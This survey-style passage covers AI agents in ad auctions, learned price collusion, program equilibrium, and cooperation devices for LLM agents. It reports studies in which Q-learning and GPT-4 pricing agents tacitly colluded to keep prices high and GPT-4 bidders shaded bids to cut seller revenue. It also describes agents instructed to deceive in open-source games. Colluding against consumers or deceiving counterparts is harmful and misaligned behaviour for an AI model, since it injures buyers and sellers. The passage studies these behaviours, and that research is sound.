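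| $15 | 2 | $20 | $18 | $2 |

The agent should bid $15. The usual proof that bidding honestly is best assumes that a bidder counts every dollar spent as a loss, but this agent counts only the value of what it wins. It can use the $6 it saved on the first space to overpay for the second.

The second-price rule still makes the agent's job easier, because the agent has to adjust only one number: the multiple of its value that it bids for every space. To get the most value within its limits, the agent should buy the spaces with the lowest price per dollar of value. If it bids 1.5 times its value everywhere, for example, it wins exactly the spaces that cost less than 1.5 times their value. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) cites a proof that bidding the same multiple everywhere is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful for ordinary profit-maximisers.

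An agent that maximises profit within a budget can use the same method with a multiple below 1. After each auction, it compares its spending with an equal share of the budget, lowering its multiple if it has spent more and raising it if it has spent less. (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe this as self-correcting, but their formula has a sign reversed and would make the agent bid more after overspending.)

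### The price of anarchy

Agents that each follow their own instructions can waste advertising space. The price of anarchy measures this waste in the worst case, as the best possible total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. When advertisers have budgets or return targets, researchers usually measure value by liquid welfare, the most that advertisers could pay for what they receive without violating those constraints.

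Suppose space X is worth $100 to advertiser A and nothing to B, while space Y is worth $1 to A and $100 to B. The best allocation gives X to A and Y to B, for a total value of $200. Each advertiser's agent has a target of at least a dollar of value for every dollar it spends. A's agent bids 150 times its value, and B's agent bids its true value. A wins X for nothing and wins Y with a bid of $150, paying B's bid of $100. A gets $101 of value for $100, which meets its target. B's agent would have to pay $150 to win Y, which would break its own target. Neither agent can do better by changing its bids, but the total value is only $101.

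The outcome can't get much worse than this. Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2019 that the price of anarchy in second-price auctions is at most 2 if agents bid a uniform multiple of their values. The argument is short when all agents have the same target as A and B and no budgets. Such agents bid at least their full values, since bidding less would only lose them items priced below their value.

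Call the total value in equilibrium *W*, and compare this equilibrium with the best allocation:

- Where the best allocation's winner also wins in equilibrium, no value is lost. These spaces contribute at most *W* to the best total.
- Where somebody else wins, the advertiser that should have won bid at least its value and lost. The actual winner therefore paid at least that value. Because of the targets, all payments together are at most *W*, so these spaces also contribute at most *W* to the best total.

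The best total is therefore at most 2*W*. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the same bound holds for VCG with several slots, and for first-price auctions if agents have return targets but no budgets. For GSP, the loss has no fixed limit under a broad definition of equilibrium.

Bidding agents may also never reach an equilibrium. The survey describes a case with three agents whose bids can cycle forever even though an equilibrium exists. But for some learning methods, researchers have proved that agents achieve at least half the best possible total while still adjusting their bids.

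### When the platform also writes the bidder

The company that runs the auction often supplies the bidding agents as well. The 2024 survey, whose authors all work at Google, argues that this makes advertising much simpler and improves results, because agents can react to predictions in real time. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) adds that the platform has all the data that advertising produces, and can therefore calculate what a view is worth to an advertiser, which a small shop could hardly do itself.

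However, the platform's interests differ from the advertiser's. In the example with two $10 spaces, the agent's higher bid cut the advertiser's profit from $6 to $2. It also raised the platform's revenue from $14 to $18, assuming that the agent's honest bid of $10 would otherwise have set the price of the second space. More generally, an agent that maximises value normally spends until it reaches a limit. When every agent does so, the platform's revenue equals the liquid welfare, and the advertisers keep only the margin built into their targets.

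Advertisers can protect themselves with a stricter target. If the advertiser in the example had asked for $2 of value per dollar, its agent would have bought only the cheap space. But to choose the best target, the advertiser has to guess how the agents will respond to it. The same settings can also lead to several equilibria, so it isn't obvious what it means for honest settings to be best. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) addresses this problem.

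Some uses of the platform's knowledge both make the auction more efficient and raise the platform's revenue. Suppose the platform sets each advertiser a minimum price of 90 per cent of the value it has estimated for that advertiser. A must now pay $90 for X and can no longer afford to overpay for Y. B gets Y, so the total value rises from $101 to $200 and the platform's revenue from $100 to at least $180. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a proof that minimum prices this accurate reduce the price of anarchy from 2 to 1.1. For the winner, a minimum price has much the same effect as a rival bid invented by the auctioneer.

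An advertiser that sets a target cost per sale can tell from its actual sales whether the agent's predictions were too optimistic. It is harder to notice when an agent meets the target but could have met it more cheaply. Advertisers can use their own agents or buy them from another company, though these agents may lack the platform's data. The platform can also restrict outside agents. In 2006, search engines required bidding software to have their approval, and Yahoo limited how often the software could change bids. Edelman and colleagues thought it unlikely that search engines would approve software that let advertisers collude.

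### Learning to keep prices high

Agents can also learn to collude without being instructed to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two simulated shops that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the long-run profit to expect from each price in each situation. The programs could choose from 15 prices, and the situation was defined only by the last price each shop had charged. They chose at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated profit.

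After training, the shops earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist controlling both could have made. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The threat of punishment mattered, because programs that gave little weight to future profits charged much lower prices, and their share of the extra profit fell from more than 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

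Banchio and Skrzypacz found that the auction rule affects what bidding agents learn. In their simulations, two Q-learning agents repeatedly competed for an item worth 1 to each, choosing bids in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. The researchers ran a thousand simulations of a million auctions each. The seller earned an average of 0.95 per auction under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules.

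These agents kept no record of each other's bids, so they could not deliberately punish each other. The researchers tested several explanations, and the evidence best supported one based on how agents search for better bids. Suppose both bid 0.30 and one tries 0.50. Under first-price rules, it wins but soon learns that 0.35 would have been enough. The two bids stay close together, and when they next match at a slightly higher level, both agents earn less than they did at 0.30 and tend to drift back toward it. Under second-price rules, the winner's own bid doesn't affect its payment, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

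In the first-price auction, bids rose close to the competitive level when the seller told agents the lowest bid that would have won. The agents could then calculate what every possible bid would have earned, including that returning to 0.30 against a rival at 0.35 would earn nothing. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price rules. However, *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the low revenue appeared with specific Q-learning agents that were identical to each other.

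### Language models as pricing agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs in a similar market with GPT-4. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself notes for the next period. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

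The researchers tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profit. In the other, they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused one led to higher prices and almost monopoly profits. In February 2026, the researchers tested that prompt again with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods, with a production cost of 1 per unit.

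| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentioning lower prices | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Reasoning about price wars explains part of this behaviour. Agents with the profit-focused prompt wrote about avoiding price wars more often. To test whether this reasoning influenced their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price.

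The same researchers had GPT-4 agents bid in first-price auctions. Agents whose prompt included a sentence reminding them that low bids increase profit often bid well below the item's value, which reduced the seller's revenue. These agents made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

### Would it happen in a real market?

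The early experiments have an obvious weakness in how long the programs took to learn. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if prices changed every hour. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that they would also lose money while experimenting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses a more modern method that learns about similar prices together instead of one at a time. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly price changes. In 36 per cent of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

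This objection largely does not apply to language models, because they have already been trained. The 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' experiment would last less than two weeks if sellers set prices once an hour. The objection is also weaker for advertising, where an agent that bids in 10,000 auctions a day would reach a million in about three months.

Critics also question whether the simulated agents resemble real ones. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites experiments in which collusion disappeared when the programs explored enough, or when they met rivals they had not trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls the usual assumption of identical settings highly unrealistic, although its results suggest that differences between pricing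 programs can increase collusion. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two agents had different prompts. The agent with the profit-focused prompt charged more and earned less than its rival, so its owner has a reason to change the prompt.

Timing also affects whether pricing programs collude. Most simulations have all agents change their prices together or take turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two shops' Q-learning programs change prices at random times and varied how often the changes coincided. Programs without memory colluded only when their changes often coincided, as did programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded even when the changes were independent.

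Frick cites some evidence from real markets in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third over about two years after nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. When only one station adopted them, its margins did not change significantly. This pattern fits learned collusion, though data on margins can't show what strategies the programs were following.

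### Rules for agents that never agreed

Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies, and these agents make none. Conjeaud and colleagues note that early legal work found that tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms does not breach the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. American officials still expect companies to understand their software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

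A well-meaning seller may find this hard to act on. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. Regulating prompts may not help much either. In theory, sellers who care less about future profits should collude less, but when the researchers told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits, the average price stayed at 1.69.

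Other proposals rely on inspecting the code, looking for statistical signs of collusion in the prices, or restricting the data that agents receive. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest adding random delays to price changes. They also warn against rules that make prices public and require everyone to change them at the same time. Western Australia has had such a rule for petrol stations since 2001, and most academic studies have linked it to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations choose when to change them, and its policy increased competition.

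## Programs that can read each other's code

Pricing agents can learn about a rival's strategy only from its past behaviour. Programs, unlike human players, can also read each other's complete source code before they move. Suppose the two companies with database agents each submit a program that reads the other's code and then decides whether to answer queries. As before, each company gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

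*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the moves are programs. Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest cooperative program to earlier work by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), and *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the concept.

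### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It doesn't need special access to its own text, because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce themselves, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out.

If both companies submit this program, the texts match and each company gets 2. If A submits a different program, B's program defects, so A gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same is true for B, so neither company gains by changing only its own program. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played once and no arbiter enforces a deal.

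Tennenholtz extended this to any game with finitely many players and moves. An agent's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. A program equilibrium can give the agents any combination of payoffs that they can produce by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, as long as each agent gets at least its threat point.

Tennenholtz's proof uses a program that contains an agreed strategy for every agent and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the submitted texts match, the agents play the agreed strategies. If one agent's text differs, the others hold that agent to its threat point, so it gains nothing by deviating. With two agents, no equilibrium can give either one less than its threat point, because each could submit a program that ignores the other and plays its safest strategy.

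In the database game, each company's threat point is 1. If A cooperates with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A gets 1 − *p* + 2*q* and B gets 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Any *p* and *q* that give both companies at least 1 can form an equilibrium, so the theorem leaves a wide range of outcomes for the companies to negotiate over. For example, A could answer every query while B answers half. B would then get 2.5 and A only 1, the same as if both defected.

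Exact matching is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria that rely on it "very brittle". If one company adds a comment or renames a variable, the programs defect against each other, even though they would otherwise have behaved identically. Two companies that independently had the same idea would almost certainly write different code.

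### Proving that the other program will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that, instead of comparing texts, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

Two such programs seem to be caught in a circle, since what A can prove about B depends on what B can prove about A. One might expect both searches to fail. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they succeed. Roughly, if a logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate":

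1. Suppose the statement had a proof.
2. Both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The programs' own logical system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that the statement would be true if it had a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program must stop searching for a proof at some point. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that the programs still cooperate when the length of proofs is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) contains a computer-checked version of this result and a proof that nobody can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other will cooperate, and the logical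 system proves only true statements.

A program's default move, the one it makes when it finds no proof, can decide the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate plays one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and their logical system treats the two words alike, so the programs must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit the first program, it must be the one that defects, and it gets 3 while the second gets 0.

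Proofs about ordinary software are much harder to find. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers formal verification hopeless in practice when an opponent wrote the program. In a 2013 tournament where programs received their opponents' source code, the top three ignored it and played randomly.

### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the move. Without the random step, two of these programs would simulate each other forever. With it, the process ends:

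1. A's program draws a random number. In 5 per cent of cases it cooperates at once, and in the rest it simulates B's program.
2. The simulated B also has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates A.
3. Every further simulation has the same chance of stopping. The chain has 20 links on average, and the probability that it exceeds 100 is only 0.6 per cent.
4. The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that simulated it copies this move, as does the one before, until the real A cooperates.

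B's program goes through the same steps, so both companies get 2. An opponent that always defects gets 3 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1. More generally, if the immediate-cooperation probability is ε and the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the opponent gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q* on average. As long as ε is below one half, the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. This assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game.

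This program responds only to behaviour, so comments and variable names no longer matter. Extending it to three players is harder. As Cooper and colleagues explain, each program would then simulate two others. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations would tend to grow. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* presents programs that finish running with more than two players, including when the players hold private information.

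### Making conflicts cheaper

Readable programs let principals commit to a deal, but the principals may still disagree about which one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for improvements that don't require settling that dispute. In a safe Pareto improvement, the principals change their agents' instructions so that no principal ends up worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have played under those.

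In one example, two countries want the same desert and delegate the decision to representatives. Each representative can send an army and either demand the desert or yield it.

| | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a war. The representatives could also leave their armies at home, but a country without an army would be defenseless against one that had sent its own, so both send armies.

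The countries can instead tell their representatives to send no armies but to act as if each country gets −3 when their demands clash. The representatives face the same table as before and should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1. The other results don't change. Each instruction takes effect only if the other country gives the matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the countries can arrange this as a program equilibrium.

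Neither country has to predict who will win or how likely a war is. If each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger if they would clash more often.

The argument assumes that representatives ignore moves that are always worse than another available move, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a representative that knows a clash is now harmless might make demands more often unless it treats the artificial penalty as real.

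Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob is unharmed if she carries out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adopt such a surrogate goal.

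The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat and measured how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in to each. An instruction in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, worked much better, and so did a procedure with three calls to the model. The first call detects a threat to burn money, the second translates it into an ordinary threat, and the third responds to the translation. The third call never receives the original, so it can't treat the threat as harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

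These were old models, and they were poor at bargaining to begin with. In early trials, even the stronger ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions to prevent this.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another form of safe improvement, in which programs "renegotiate" by switching to a result that is better for both sides if their default moves would lead to a wasteful one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) has agents play a game with meaningless tokens after their principals commit to real actions for each result. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, allowing payments between the principals made improvements much more common and more valuable. But many games have several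 safe improvements, and the principals must agree on one. Payments tended to make this choice harder, because they let the principals bargain over how to divide the gains.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategies written as code. They used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. Replacing all names with random strings lowered this only to 84 per cent. The test is narrow, however, because a program that always cooperates gets the same label as one that punishes defection. An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to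 distinguish between the two.

The researchers then had Kimi K2 agents write programs for repeated games. Over ten matches of ten rounds each, paired agents revised their programs with access to each other's previous code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where useful. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later, as the agents adapted to what they had already seen.

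Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. With ten rounds per match, however, programs can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code, so these results provide little evidence about cooperation in a single round.

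Glass wrote nine strategies as short prose documents instead of code. In each encounter, the first player holds 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and made the decision that the first player's strategy required. Each strategy played every other strategy and itself in both roles, for a total of 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The table shows five of the nine strategies.

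| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | players that would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperative players that are not too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | players that would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | everybody | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | 40.4 |

The scoring favours conditional cooperation, because receiving half the units is worth about five times what a player gives up by sharing. The model interpreting the documents also had to resolve a circularity when two Mirrors met, since each one's move depended on the other's. Their documents were consistent with either both players sharing or both taking, so the cooperation in that case came from the model's choice of sharing.

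Glass then let successful strategies spread from 2,000 random starting populations. In about 80 per cent of them, the Cooperation coalition survived and Generous almost died out. In the rest, Generous survived because Chivalry protected it. Transparency thus made selfishness a losing strategy but did not determine which kind of cooperation would prevail.

### Secret code and unreadable weights

In Tennenholtz's model, a company can't publish a cooperative program and run a different one, because both companies hand their programs to a computer that compares and runs them. In practice, companies that don't trust each other would need someone they both trust to operate that computer, much as they would need to trust a mediator or whoever enforces a contract.

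Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the first player chooses, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. Testing a program instead of reading it has the same weakness if the program can recognise the tests. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes the requirement for safe Pareto improvements by using commitments that others can verify after the game.

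Even if an LLM agent honestly discloses its source code, other agents may not be able to predict what it will do. The code may be a few lines that call a model, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a short program. One option is to have the model write a short program that makes the move, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. This works if the agent can specify its decision in advance. A strategy written in prose is more flexible, but it reveals what the agent will do only if something makes the agent follow it.

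Agents might instead rely on evidence that they think alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and a score for their similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of trials when the score was 80 per cent, but it stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

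Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the database payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2*x* at a score of *x* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50 per cent. Critics object that an agent's choice doesn't cause the other's choice, so defecting still has a higher payoff whatever the other does.

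A score is also easier to fake than a proof. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A defector could exploit such an agent by presenting a high score.

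## Four ways to make selfish agents cooperate in social dilemmas

Two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round, but few agents have code that others can read and trust. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four devices that don't require such code: repeating the game, showing agents each other's records, offering them a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. With each device, agents can still act as they would have without it, and no outsider adds money.

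The two database agents can illustrate all four ways. As before, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### Meeting again

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two agents play another. An agent using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If both use it, each expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

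2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

A defector gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. With δ = 1/2, the agents can expect one later round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in that round, whatever had happened before. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

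Repetition also allows many other equilibria. According to results called folk theorems, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than the others could limit it to. The database agents could take turns exploiting each other for an average of 1.5 each, or settle on averages of 1.1 for one and 2.45 for the other. Tennenholtz's theorem about programs that read each other allows a similar range, but there the punishment comes in the same round.

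Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, every program played every other for 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other program's last move. Unlike grim trigger, it resumes cooperating once its opponent does. It won again when Axelrod held a second tournament after publishing the results of the first.

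For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), researchers got the surviving Fortran programs running again. Tit for tat still won, but the researchers found that the original set of opponents had been especially favourable to it, so its victory doesn't show that it is the best choice against every population of agents.

### Strangers with a record

Agents on an open network may never meet the same partner twice, but they can still punish defectors if each agent sees how its current partner treated others. If every later partner defects against a known defector, defecting gains an agent 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore again requires δ ≥ 1/2, where δ is now the probability of playing another round with any partner.

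Punishers need some protection, however. Suppose B has cheated an innocent partner and now meets A. A ought to punish B by defecting, but A's next partner may see only that A defected and punish A for it. A can avoid this by cooperating with B and leaving the punishment to others, which is called second-order free riding. An agent that cooperates with everybody never cheats, but if enough agents do this, cheats go unpunished.

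A longer record can solve this problem by also showing whom A played against and what that partner had done before. Under a rule that the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. A can then punish B without losing its own good standing. In theory, this higher-order information should therefore make cooperation easier to sustain than a plain list of past moves would.

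### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that follows a public rule to play for any agent that delegates its move. In the database game, a good mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The option to delegate adds a row and a column to the game.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
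| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by delegating as by choosing for itself, and it gets more if B also delegates. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and each gets 2. Game theorists call an outcome that agents sustain this way a mediated equilibrium.

The mediator's second instruction matters as much as its first. If the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, B could defect and collect 3, and A would have no reason to delegate.

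### Paying for defection

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both companies agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator *t*. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for A in both cases if *t* is more than 1. With a payment of 2, the game looks like this.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
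|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both agents now cooperate, so neither has to pay, but both must sign first. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that promises of payment that each side makes independently do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Contracts can also achieve outcomes that the other three devices cannot. Suppose one agent can either keep 1 or give it up to produce 10 for another agent. The first agent can always secure 1 alone, so no threat or mediator can make it help. If the other agent commits to paying 5 for the help, each ends up with 5. But this works only if the agents have a means of payment that both value.

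### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four devices. If an outcome of a game would give every agent more than some Nash equilibrium does, then under each device the agents can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium that still holds from any point in the game onwards, so no agent relies on a threat that it would be unwilling to carry out. For repetition and reputation, another round must be sufficiently likely, and for reputation the agents also need the full higher-order record. If they see only past moves, or only the last few rounds, the researchers prove the result for ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which threats don't have to be credible.

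The theorem does not guarantee that agents will cooperate. If all other agents always defect and refuse every contract, a single agent gains nothing by cooperating, delegating or signing, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under every device.

Some kinds of contract avoid this problem. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved that if learning agents can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare. However, according to Tewolde and colleagues, such contracts can divide the gains very unequally.

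Three other familiar remedies fail even in theory: letting agents talk before the game, letting one agent commit to its move first, and having an outsider recommend moves. None of these changes what an agent gets by defecting, so defection stays dominant.

### Six models, four games

Since all four devices can support cooperation in theory, Tewolde and colleagues tested which ones language models can actually use. They added three other social dilemmas to the prisoner's dilemma:

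- **Traveller's dilemma:** two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that number. Otherwise the agent with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both would do well at 5, but each has a reason to undercut the other until they reach 2.
- **Public goods:** three agents each decide whether to contribute 1 unit. The total grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it gave.
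- **Trust game:** one agent decides whether to invest more money with a second agent, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't, but the second agent can get 20 by keeping everything.

The six LLM agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They tried every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

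In the repetition and reputation games, the probability of another round was 0.8 and the agents saw the last three rounds. This should be enough to deter defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 but can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over the next three rounds alone. In the mediation and contract games, every agent proposed a design, and the group chose one by approval voting. The agents then decided whether to use the chosen mediator or, in the contract games, whether to sign the chosen contract.

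The table gives the agents' average payoff on a scale from 0 per cent (everybody defects) to 100 per cent (everybody cooperates). "Moves only" means that agents saw their partners' past moves but not the moves of those partners' earlier opponents.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
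| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, moves only | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, higher-order | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including the models that don't reason before they answer. Contracts had the highest average, but much of their lead came from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did best, and most models had trouble writing a contract that made cooperation stable.

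Reputation failed, and higher-order information, which should have helped, made the agents less cooperative. The agents reliably punished defectors but did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models also defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, and these defections then appeared in the records their partners saw.

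Agents may also have trouble with long records. In another prisoner's dilemma test, Tewolde and colleagues found that showing agents fewer past rounds tended to increase cooperation under reputation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a similar effect in repeated games with histories of up to 80 rounds. But in the CoopEval experiment, showing two, three or four rounds made little difference under repetition.

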